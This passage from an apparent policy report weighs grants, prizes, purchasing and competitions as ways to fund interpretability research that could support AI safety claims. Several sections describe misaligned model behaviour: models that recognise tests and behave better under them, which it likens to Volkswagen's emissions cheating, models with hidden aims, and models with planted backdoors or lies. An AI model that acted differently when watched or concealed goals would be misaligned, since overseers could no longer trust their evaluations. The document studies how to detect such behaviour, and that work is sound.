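| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Trial results | Yes, controlled trials | Yes, no sale without approval | Trials became routine, fewer new drugs appeared |
| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | No exhaust | Not at a reasonable price | Doubtful | California scaled back the rule |
| Explanations, 1976 and 2018 | None for faithfulness | For simple scoring systems | Yes, damages and fines | Explanations that outsiders can't check |

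A few cases can't prove a rule, and a different selection might produce a different list. Hart's wider review of environmental regulation gives this list some support. His twelve conditions for innovation include a promising technical path, credible enforcement and standards that specify results, but he warns that no condition or combination guarantees success.

In 2026, interpretability comes fairly close to having a measurable result for known hazards. A regulator could keep a secret set of requests for help with weapons and measure how often a developer's probe misses one or raises a false alarm, much like measuring a car's emissions in grams per mile. For hidden aims, the regulator can measure only how well a tool finds aims that people have planted in a model.

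Even a good measuring instrument can fail if the product recognises the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them, which Hart describes as innovating to get around the rules. An AI model might also recognise tests and behave better during them, without anyone at the company intending it, and Claude Mythos Preview apparently recognised some of its tests. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the open road. Checking a model's internals for test awareness may be part of the solution for AI, which would make interpretability useful to the regulator whatever method the developer chose.

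The penalties for AI developers are less credible than the FDA's. The American state laws mainly punish a failure to publish or report, and Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act. A stronger law could block releases, but if no leading model met the standard, the government would have to block them all or back down. Chrysler may have bet that the government would back down. The threat is more credible once one company complies, because customers then have an alternative and regulators know the standard can be met. Hart observes that Tesla's electric cars showed regulators what was possible in the car industry. In AI, a single developer with a scan that had passed a blind audit could add more to a mandate's credibility than a larger fine would.

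Whether a method is achievable depends on what it is meant to show. Researchers have shown in experiments that probes for known hazards work, but developers would still need to make them reliable at full scale, which is roughly where the catalytic converter stood in 1970. Nobody has a working pilot version of a scan that could rule out every hidden aim, so such a scan would fall outside the National Research Council's definition of technology forcing. On the hardest models in AuditBench, internal tools did slightly worse than chat alone. A legislature that required such a scan now would be in California's position in 1990, and could expect lobbying, delay or a weaker standard.

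Developers might also meet a demanding standard without learning much about their models. *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a law review article, finds that industry met nearly all of one set of first-round pollution standards by adding existing technology at the end of the pipe. The catalytic converter also cleans up exhaust after the engine has produced it. The AI equivalent would be a filter that blocks dangerous answers after the model has written them. A working filter would serve the law's purpose by preventing harm, but it would not show whether the model had a hidden aim.

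Governments can sometimes make a method practical themselves. While the 1970 act was forcing power stations to cut sulphur dioxide, the EPA helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs of scrubber, the equipment that removes the gas from smoke. Hart says this programme played a vital part in making compliance far cheaper than industry had predicted.

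## Government grants and research programmes

The EPA could pay for scrubber pilot plants because engineers knew what a scrubber had to do and had competing designs to test. Nobody has a comparable design for a scan that rules out hidden aims in an AI model, so a government that wants such a scan has to pay people to look for a design, usually through grants.

### How a grant steers research

A funder first influences research through its call for proposals. If a call asks for tools that help soldiers use AI, a team that studies hidden aims in AI systems must adapt its proposal or look for money elsewhere. The choice of reviewers also affects which proposals are funded, because academics often favour new methods, while officials who will have to use the results have more reason to favour working tools.

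Grant recipients usually owe the funder work and a report, but no particular result, so a team whose idea fails can keep the money. This protects ambitious research, because a team that had to repay the grant after a failure would choose a less risky project. But the funder may learn little from the work unless the grant requires a test that the idea could fail.

### Explanations for the people who use AI

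DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) shows how much depends on the call for proposals. It ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to its own retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In a 2016 briefing for bidders, DARPA described the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst who might need to know why software had flagged some activity. With a good explanation, she would know when to trust the software and when it was likely to fail.

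According to the website of XAITK, the programme's software toolkit, some teams built models and interfaces that could explain decisions, others studied the psychology of explanation, and evaluators tested the results on data analysis and autonomous systems.

In slides shown to the National Academies in July 2021, DARPA reported user studies with 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Researchers at Berkeley let people advise a self-driving system through written rules, which made it safer and raised trust more than explanations alone did. Gunning and colleagues add that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong.

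*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how one team tested its explanations of an AI helper's behaviour in a small game based on the strategy game StarCraft 2. Participants first did the whole task alone, then worked with the helper, and then received the explanations. The explanations improved participants' mental models (their beliefs about how the helper worked) and their performance alongside it. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. It also had to correct some "impressively wrong" beliefs about the helper.

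These findings about people are useful, but they give little support to a safety claim, because a user can like and trust an explanation that misdescribes the model. Performance is a tougher test, because a false explanation should sometimes lead a player to make a bad decision, but a study can detect this only in situations that come up during play. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha set appropriate trust as the goal. For a faulty system, that would mean less trust, so a rise in trust isn't a success in itself.

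XAI also paid for some work closer to safety. The same slides describe researchers using adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network, to estimate the trigger of a planted backdoor. Somebody chose the trigger, so the estimate can be checked against it, and a funder could score this work the same way as a blind audit. But DARPA had asked for explanations that help users, and the user studies measured whether they did.

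### Two programmes aimed at safety

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, invited proposals for its $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, funded in part by the charity Open Philanthropy. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards that October. Applicants had to explain how they would show that a system was safe. The call invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that tests of outputs would miss. It excluded projects that would make systems safer only by making them better at ordinary tasks. The programme also covered robots, vehicles and other machines that learn, so interpretability projects had to compete with quite different kinds of safety research.

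The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing all the money among those projects would give an average of £450,000 each, but the true average is probably lower because the institute planned a second round for the summer.

Interpretability is one field in the institute's research agenda, which also includes cryptography, game theory and learning theory, so the project spends less than £27 million on interpretability. But the institute's interpretability questions are closer to a safety case than XAI's were. For example, to test whether several lie detectors together outperform a single probe, researchers would count the lies each arrangement missed and the honest answers it flagged. The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

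### AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told DARPA to launch a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. The programme, AI Forge, held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, which DARPA released in June, sets out 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA plans to update them every six months.

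NSF describes the challenges as a consensus among the companies, agencies and other government participants. Neither NSF nor DARPA mentions universities taking part in the workshop, although universities will do the research. Agreement with the companies is useful because they know their models best and the programme needs their help, but a company could oppose a question whose answer might embarrass it.

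The projects are short and fairly small. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year's work, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information from universities. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the programme's online platform, gives a cap of $1.5 million for first-round awards, including salaries and overheads. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately.

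In an October announcement, the Department of War described AI Forge as a $40 million programme but didn't say what period the money covers (reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*). At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects across all three subjects, before any spending on computing or administration.

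Riverside Research handles the applications and passes them to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Each winning university signs a subcontract for 12 months of work, and the team demonstrates its results to the council at the end. This gives the council something to judge besides a published paper. The demonstration could still be misleading if the team chooses which examples to show, so the council would learn more by supplying its own test cases. Teams should also release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so that anyone can use it.

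DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions. A university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and control has to choose between them. If all 129 institutions submitted proposals, spread evenly across the 15 challenges, each challenge would receive eight or nine. But with only several awards a year, many challenges would probably have no project in a given year.

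Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part in less senior roles, subject to approval.

GovSignals showed no active projects in late August 2026, and DARPA's programme page listed no awards in late October. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had a research agenda and many interested universities, but no published results.

### Which challenges would support a safety claim

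DARPA uses "interpretability" broadly to mean making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. It wants tools that suit particular users and do well on benchmarks based on military missions. Work on the five interpretability challenges would therefore help different people, and only some of that work would help someone who has to judge a safety claim.

| Challenge | Main users | What it could add to a safety claim |
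|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of behaviour and use them to predict it | Operators and auditors | The most, if researchers count wrong predictions |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without access to internals | Operators and accident investigators | Evidence about known failures, less about untested inputs |
| Generate explanations automatically for different users | Operators | Error rates, if the automatic checks are sound |
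| Trace an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools | Operators and auditors | A good deal, if the trace matches what happens inside |
| Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research | Scientists | Little directly, though better ways to check automated judges could help |

DARPA's first challenge comes closest to meeting the conditions for safety-relevant understanding. DARPA objects that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and asks which mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress. A team could publish predictions of what a model will do on 1,000 new inputs, then run the model. The share of wrong predictions would give an error rate that another team could check.

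The second challenge explicitly rules out using a model's internals. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database after working for six hours. Investigators might rerun the session with one early instruction changed and see whether the agent still deletes the database. This would be valuable after an accident and would suit researchers who can't see inside the model. But a company that traced 50 such failures would still not know how many others it had yet to see.

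DARPA anticipates the main danger in the third challenge, which is that automatic explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful" and lead people to trust a system too much. It therefore wants continuous verification alongside the explanations. For a safety claim, the verification would be more useful than the explanations, though an operator with 30 seconds to decide might reasonably care more about a clear answer.

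The other two subjects, control and robustness, also include work that would help with a safety case. One control challenge is to develop tests that estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures and still work on models that recognise when they are being tested. The results would contribute to an assurance case, the equivalent of a safety case, alongside evidence from interpretability. One robustness challenge is to develop tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the corrupted training data that caused it. A government that wanted support for safety claims might do better to fund these two challenges than the fifth interpretability challenge.

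*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the programme a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. Military users could provide demanding tests, but a tool that satisfies a military operator could still be far too unreliable for a regulator. The operator wants to know whether to rely on a system for a particular mission, and may be able to check its advice another way or switch it off, while a regulator has to consider everything that millions of users might ask over several years.

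### What grants have achieved in other fields

It is hard to tell whether a grant caused a success, because funders try to pick applicants who would do well anyway. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded them from the top down, so Howell could compare firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, which should have been similar apart from the money.

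An early grant of about $150,000 increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and led to more patents and revenue. Larger follow-on grants of about $1 million did much less. Howell argues that the early money let firms build prototypes to find out whether their technology worked.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, estimates how public funding for basic research affects patenting by private companies. It uses quirks in the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes give one area of medical research more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.7 patents. About half of the resulting patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a funder that counted only results in its chosen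 area would have missed much of the benefit.

Both studies support the economic case for grants, and Howell's results favour many small early grants over a few large ones. AI Forge's one-year projects partly fit that approach. But the firms Howell studied could hope for private investment once they had a working prototype. A university that builds a scan for hidden aims may find no investor, because few customers will pay for it, and the work may stop when the grant ends. A funder would then have to support the best projects for longer than Howell's results suggest.

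Neither study measures understanding. Patents would be a particularly poor measure for AI Forge, whose teams are meant to license their results openly. A better evaluation would use Howell's method to compare projects just above and just below the council's cut-off. Independent testers could check whether the funded teams' tools found more planted flaws than those of unfunded teams. With several awards a year, though, the groups would be too small to show anything but a very large effect.

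### Access to the models that matter

Research grants don't give academics access to the internals of a company's model. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) give an example from early 2025 in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. OpenAI had pioneered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but gave outsiders no access to the computations inside them. Interpretability researchers therefore concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. OpenAI has since released the weights of some smaller reasoning models, but not those of its most capable ones.

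Bau and colleagues propose a compromise based on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that Bau directs at Northeastern University. A researcher sends her experiment to the computers where the model runs. Her code might record the activity in one layer, turn a feature down, and let the model finish its answer. She gets the results back, but the weights stay on those computers. The company can monitor what she does and limit how much data she downloads.

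They recommend three things to the US government:

- steady funding for NDIF and for interpretability research at universities and companies
- a working group at NIST to write technical standards for secure access to models
- computing power reserved for interpretability research, which NSF and the energy and defence departments would provide

Bau and colleagues have a stake in these proposals. Bau would benefit from more money for NDIF, and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability startup. Bau and colleagues also write that, with the right tools, no mystery inside an AI system is beyond human reach, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They point out that researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. That shows that people can learn something from a system that plays better than they do, but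 not that they could find everything the system had learned.

The access proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Its main weakness is that NDIF has mostly served models whose weights are already public. That work has shown that remote experiments are feasible, but not that the leading companies will allow them. A company might worry that a rival could learn its methods from the model's internal activity, or that running outsiders' code would create a new security hole. Monitoring and download limits reduce these risks but don't eliminate them.

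AI Forge promises university researchers access to leading models and large amounts of computing. In the first round, applicants request cloud computing or "model credits". These credits usually give access to a model's answers but not its internal activity. If companies offer nothing more, researchers can trace failures in the companies' best models from their outputs, but will have to study internal causes in open models.

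Companies' participation in AI Forge could give DARPA some bargaining power. DARPA tells companies on its programme page that AI Forge can improve their national security credibility and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. In exchange, DARPA could ask for the kind of access NDIF provides. If the companies refused, the government would need a mandate, because a grant to a university does not oblige a company to let the university study its model.

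### Small budgets and changing priorities

Public budgets are small compared with those of AI companies. Upadhyay and colleagues' cost estimates imply that training a leading model costs about $93 million, more than twice AI Forge's entire $40 million. That $40 million is also only 4 percent of the yearly research spending that Anthropic's proposed law uses as a threshold. No government could match these companies by giving out more grants of this size.

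However, a useful interpretability project can cost much less than a leading model. AuditBench and Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders both used existing open models. Public money also achieves more when it funds work that developers have little reason to do themselves, such as building a shared collection of planted flaws. Funding one more sparse autoencoder would achieve much less, because companies have already trained hundreds.

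The American government can also provide larger sums when it wants to. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme to use AI in science whose funding is at least 125 times AI Forge's $40 million. The gap partly reflects a political choice. Kratsios and Vought's *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, sets out the administration's research priorities for the 2028 budget, but a new administration could change them.

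AI Forge exists because of such a list in an action plan, and a later plan could drop it just as easily. Its military purpose may protect it, because defence research often has support from both parties, but that purpose also steers the research toward what operators need. The programme's short cycle limits the damage from any one change of priorities, since a project that has begun needs only a year to finish. But a research group can't easily keep its best people if it has to win a new award every year, and one-year projects are poorly suited to studying how well a method keeps working over several generations of models.

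Grants also tend to reward papers, and Orgad and colleagues blame this incentive for many interpretability methods that nobody uses. A funder can reduce the problem by paying for something other than a paper, as AI Forge does with its final demonstration. In its October announcement, the Department of War warns that narrow measures of activity encourage organisations "to report volume instead of mission outcomes", and promises measures that outsiders can audit. However, these measures are for the department's laboratories and research centres, not for the university teams in AI Forge. For those teams, the equivalent would be a test on flaws that the council had kept secret. Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, uses a sealed test of this kind in a competition.

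### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some people who worry about AI safety fear that if publicly funded interpretability research succeeds, it will also help companies build more powerful models. Bau and colleagues give them some reason to worry by presenting interpretability as the route to American dominance in AI and arguing that it would make possible ambitious applications that nobody can build today. AI Forge's sponsors also expect its research to speed up AI adoption by industry and government. Because teams publish under open licences, any developer could use a finding that happened to make models more capable.

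A funder can't completely avoid helping product development, because the same finding can serve both safety and products, but projects differ a great deal in how much they help developers. A collection of planted flaws or a study of how often probes miss lies would mainly improve testing, while a method for correcting a model's reasoning could improve almost everything the model does.

NSF excludes work that makes systems safer only by improving their ordinary performance. This is a sensible starting point, but it is hard to apply in borderline cases because reviewers have to predict how others will use a finding. Reviewers could favour projects whose main result is an error rate, which a regulator needs and which is harder for a company to turn into a product.

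## Prizes, challenges and government purchasing

A government that knows which result it wants, such as a scan with a stated error rate, can offer to pay for that result and leave the research to others. Unlike a grant recipient, a team that competes for a prize covers its own costs and gets nothing unless it succeeds.

### The same research, paid for in two ways

Suppose five teams have different ideas for a scan that finds hidden aims. Each needs 2 million to try its idea and has an independent 15 percent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44 percent. Five grants would therefore cost the government 10 million and give it a 56 percent chance of at least one working scan.

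A prize must exceed 10 million, because the teams will enter only if they expect to recover their costs on average. If the winners share the prize, the government pays it 56 percent of the time, so it has to offer about 18 million (10 million divided by 0.556).

| | Five grants | One shared prize |
|---|---|---|
| Amount offered | 2 million per team | 18 million in total |
| Chance of at least one working scan | 56% | 56% |
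| Average cost to the government | 10 million | 10 million |
| Cost if every team fails | 10 million | Nothing |
| Most that a team can lose | Nothing | 2 million |

The prize works better if the government is a poor judge of teams. Suppose five weaker teams also want the money, each with a 2 percent chance of success. A government that can't tell the teams apart and awards five grants at random has only a 36 percent chance of getting a working scan. With a prize, the weaker teams won't enter if they know their own odds, because each would spend 2 million to win about 250,000 on average.

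But the prize moves the risk to the teams. Each has an 85 percent chance of losing 2 million, which a large company can absorb and a university group usually can't. If two of the five teams can't raise the money, the chance of a working scan falls to 39 percent. The other three would share the prize with fewer rivals, so the government would pay about 7 million on average for 6 million of research.

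The government could also mix the two, paying each team 1 million in advance and offering a prize of 9 million. The average cost would still be 10 million, but each team would have to raise only half as much money.

### When a useless scan can win

These sums assume that the government can tell a working scan from a useless one. If its test wrongly passes 10 percent of useless scans, more than a third of the scans that pass will not work.

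A team could also skip the research. If its four rivals do real work, a team that spends 100,000 on a worthless scan would win about 1.1 million on average, for a profit of 1 million. Doing the real project would win 2.7 million on average, but the profit would be only 0.7 million. The prize would therefore reward cheap entries more than research. A performance standard that useless scans can pass also encourages this kind of token compliance.

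### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance market commitment ties the reward to sales of the finished product. The best-known example was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for it in 2007. Under the scheme, described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year would earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as a top-up on its early sales.

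The donors tied the money to promised capacity because, with a simple subsidy on each dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2018, nearly half the children in eligible countries were getting the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, credit the vaccine with saving about 700,000 lives. They concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, but they roughly compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries received without such a commitment. Coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

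The scheme did much less for research. *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), Boston Consulting Group's evaluation for Gavi, the alliance that ran the scheme, finds that it had "very little influence" on the speed of development. Two suitable vaccines were already in late-stage development and arrived about when their makers, Pfizer and GSK, had expected. The commitment did lead both companies to add manufacturing capacity. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019 and had also received grants.

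MSF, the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, is harsher in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). It calculates that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK and argues that the price was higher than necessary. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price had to be high enough to persuade companies to take part, whatever the vaccine cost to make. On their assumptions, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse $2. They accept that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price.

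The case is good evidence that a promise to buy can get factories built for a known product, but weak evidence that it can get a new one invented. A scan for hidden aims is further from completion than either company's vaccine was. Boston Consulting Group concludes that early, complex products probably need several kinds of incentive at once. Kremer and colleagues likewise see purchase commitments as a supplement to research grants.

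For products that are still far off, Kremer and colleagues want users to pay part of the price, as a check against products that meet the written specification but nobody wants. This check would work less well if the users were AI developers, because a developer might refuse to pay for a scan either because it doesn't work or because it works and might delay a release. A government agency that has to rely on the model would be a better judge.

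### Governments as customers

Governments also buy AI systems and could favour the ones that people understand better. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends this for high-stakes federal uses. When comparing bids, agencies would count a lack of understanding of a system's inner workings against it.

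For example, suppose one company offers an agency an opaque system for 10 million, and another offers a system with internal checks for 11 million. A serious failure would cost the agency 100 million. If the checks cut the chance of one from 3 percent to 1 percent, they save the agency 2 million on average. The agency should then add 2 million to the first bid when comparing the two, and choose the second because it is cheaper overall.

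But nobody can currently supply the 3 percent and 1 percent figures, and if the agency made up a number, bidders would compete on appearances. The memo acknowledges that a preference would require ranking interpretability efforts, that disclosure alone might not provide a ranking, and that standard measures may be premature.

The memo also suggests that agencies become the first buyers of interpretability tools, before private customers are ready. A first buyer doesn't need a finished specification, because it can try an early version, ask for changes and cancel the contract if the tool doesn't help. The developer gets income and a real user. The drawback, as with AI Forge, is that the agency's needs, rather than a regulator's, would shape the work.

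### Competitions with known answers

Several competitions have tried to measure how well interpretability tools work. The SaTML 2024 competition, named after a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used a photo-labelling network in which the organisers had planted backdoors, also called trojans. For instance, a fork in a picture could make the network label the picture a cicada. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on two tasks.

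In one task, entrants produced pictures or captions to help online workers pick the right trigger from eight options. Workers using the best earlier tool had picked correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and one entry beat that tool. In the other task, entrants had to name four secret triggers by any method. Two of the five entries had all four right, two had three, and one had only one. Triggers that changed the style of a whole image, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans, remained hard to find.

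Both perfect entries compared the network with a similar one that had no trojans. This worked in the competition, but a developer checking for a flaw that arose in training has no clean copy of its model to compare. It could use an earlier version, though that version might already have the flaw.

Language models have been harder. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a 2023 contest in which entrants saw the outputs that hidden triggers caused and had to recover the triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1. Randomly drawn sentences that resembled the sample triggers scored about as well, so a first-place prize would have rewarded a result that guessing could match.

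### Red teams against blue teams

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences funded a contest in which red teams collected examples of AI models lying and blue teams built detectors. The foundation says in *AI Interpretability* that blue teams would not know in advance what kinds of deception they would face. The research group Cadenza Labs organised the contest with the NDIF research service.

Each red team whose proposal succeeded received $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, then another $15,000 if its data met an agreed specification, according to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* lists nine dataset teams and a prize pool of $50,000 for the detectors. If all nine teams were paid in full on these terms, the test data cost $225,000 excluding computing, four and a half times as much as the prizes. A government running a similar contest would leave out most of the cost if it budgeted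 only for the prizes.

The organisers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gave consistently when it was not under pressure to lie. Detectors in one track could use the conversation and the model's answers to further questions, while those in the other could also use the model's internal activity. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted an entry.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both tracks for most of the month. Its detectors scored 0.945 with internal access and 0.926 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook it on the last day with roughly 0.97 and 0.95. Internal access added only about 0.02 for each team, and EleutherAI's internal-track detector was mainly its behavioural method with a few internal signals added. EleutherAI also found that all five simple probes it tested got at least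 one unfamiliar dataset backwards, tending to rate lies as more honest than true statements.

These scores come from two practice datasets. One was too easy, since a simple behavioural detector supplied by the organisers scored 0.96 on it. The same detector scored close to chance on the other. The final ranking depended on hidden test sets, and EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced the result. Researchers can keep using those test sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses them to compare a new detector with the contest's best internal entries, following a method fixed before anyone read the test data.

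A $50,000 pool is too small to pay for much new research. Schmidt Sciences' separate call for grant proposals on deception offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, so the smallest grant was six times the entire prize pool. Contests of this size are better for finding out which existing ideas work. Teams also had lower upfront costs, because NDIF ran the models and they didn't need their own expensive chips.

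The company Martian has offered a larger sum, $1 million, for interpretability work on how models write computer code. Code suits a prize because anyone can run it and see whether it works. The money can go to promising research as well as finished work, so it is partly a grant. Martian wants methods that explain causes, help engineers, apply beyond narrow cases and work on the largest models. These aims are reasonable, but judges would still have to decide how much progress toward them deserves an award.

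### Flaws that nobody planted

Success at finding planted flaws only partly carries over to flaws that arise in training. The longest test comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme had research teams build trojan detectors and scored them on sealed data. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports 27 tasks over four years.

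*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which models develop when they learn a misleading shortcut. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that association much like a planted trigger. Some methods from the TrojAI programme also helped to find and fix these flaws.

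Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took considerable work. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights became much less effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their own competition, calling tests on planted trojans a "basic sanity check".

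A newer contest, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, uses flaws that nobody planted. Entrants examine models submitted to a mathematics competition and have to tell whether a given model solves a problem robustly or relies on a spurious pattern. Submissions closed on 25 October 2026, and the organisers scheduled a workshop for 11 December. Like the lie-detection contest, this one lowers upfront costs, in this case by offering successful applicants the use of up to 128 high-end chips.

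The organisers know which models rely on spurious patterns because they tested the models' answers on altered problems. The contest can therefore show that a tool finds natural flaws, but only ones that a behavioural test has already found. Planted flaws don't have this limitation, since whoever planted them knows they are there even if no behavioural test can reveal them. A government should use both kinds of flaw, and treat success on planted flaws alone as a reason to keep testing a tool rather than to rely on it.

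### Writing the specification

A specification for a prize, a purchase commitment or a performance standard would have to cover roughly the same things. The figures here are illustrative.

| What to specify | Possible wording | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and models | Hidden aims in language models with more than 100 billion weights | The tool works only on small models or images |
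| Error rates | Finds at least 90% of flawed models and flags at most 5% of sound ones | A good average score hides many misses |
| Gain over behavioural tests | Finds at least half the flaws that the best behavioural test misses | The government pays for a behavioural test with a small internal addition |
| Test cases | Sealed, made by several independent teams, some unlike the practice cases | Entrants tune their tools to the test |
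| Permitted resources | No clean copy of the model, and limited computing time | The tool works only under contest conditions |
| Use after the test | Part of the payment withheld until the tool has worked on real models for a year | Success on planted flaws doesn't carry over |

The requirement to improve on behavioural tests matters most if the government wants interpretability in particular. In its grant call, Schmidt Sciences also asks for tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights. If the best behavioural test finds 58 of 100 flawed models, the wording in the table would require the new tool to find at least 21 of the other 42, so a tool that found only the same 58 would earn nothing, however well it explained them.

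Test cases also need checking for unintended clues. EleutherAI gave AI judges 120 conversations in which a model responded to a trivia question by saying, in identical words each time, that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, it did know. The judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at telling the two halves apart, apparently by guessing from how hard they found the questions. A buyer who saw only the scores might think the judges had detected something about the model's honesty.

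Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a product close to market have the strongest reason to lobby, and may push for terms that fit their own approach and exclude rivals. For example, a company that sells sparse autoencoders would benefit from a rule that entrants must produce labelled features. The government could reduce this risk by specifying only results and by not letting companies that plan to enter help draft the specification.

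The sealed test would also have to be fairly large. To show a 90 percent detection rate with 95 percent confidence, a tool would have to find 29 different flaws without a miss, about twice the number of behaviours in AuditBench. If each flaw cost as much to prepare as one red team's dataset, all 29 would cost about $725,000.

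## Why policy advocates disagree

Few people who want safer AI would object to a sealed test of interpretability tools. Preparing one might cost slightly less than the smallest award DARPA plans under AI Forge. Advocates disagree about whether governments should wait for such a test and what they should do before it exists.

### Paying for research, with or without disclosure

The Federation of American Scientists would fund interpretability and buy the results without requiring anything of developers. Its 2025 memo makes a political case as well as a technical one. It quotes a 2021 warning from a bipartisan national security commission that if AI systems behave unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. With better interpretability, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and industry could use AI in sensitive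 work with more confidence. So a politician who opposes regulation and thinks little about catastrophic risk can still vote for the funding.

The memo also makes an argument about timing. It reports that AI companies expect to need 5 to 10 years to understand models' internals reliably, although that figure comes only from a bet by Amodei. Some experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If such AI arrives first, the government would have to choose between using powerful systems it doesn't understand and slowing down while rivals go ahead.

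Besides grants and purchases, the memo recommends joint research agreements. Government security experts would attack AI systems meant for sensitive work, and interpretability researchers would help fix the weaknesses they found. This is promising because the researchers would work on real failures rather than planted ones, but it only works if companies agree to take part.

The slow budget process is a bigger problem. Under the memo's plan, a national research strategy would name interpretability as a priority. The White House budget office would then tell agencies to follow it, the agencies would write budget requests, and Congress would vote on the money. The administration is now setting research priorities for the 2028 budget year, which begins in October 2027. New money would therefore become available at about the time the memo warns human-level AI could arrive.

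The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Maggie Hassan and the Republican Jim Banks, would fund interpretability research without requiring interpretability. The Department of Homeland Security would run prize competitions in interpretability and in resistance to attack, with $10 million over five budget years. Split evenly between the two fields, that would give interpretability about $1 million a year, whereas Watney asked Congress in 2023 for an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The department would have to consider whether an entry advances general principles, helps in high-risk uses and might lead to standards, but would not have to consider how often the method is wrong. In May, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the bill listed no action since its introduction.

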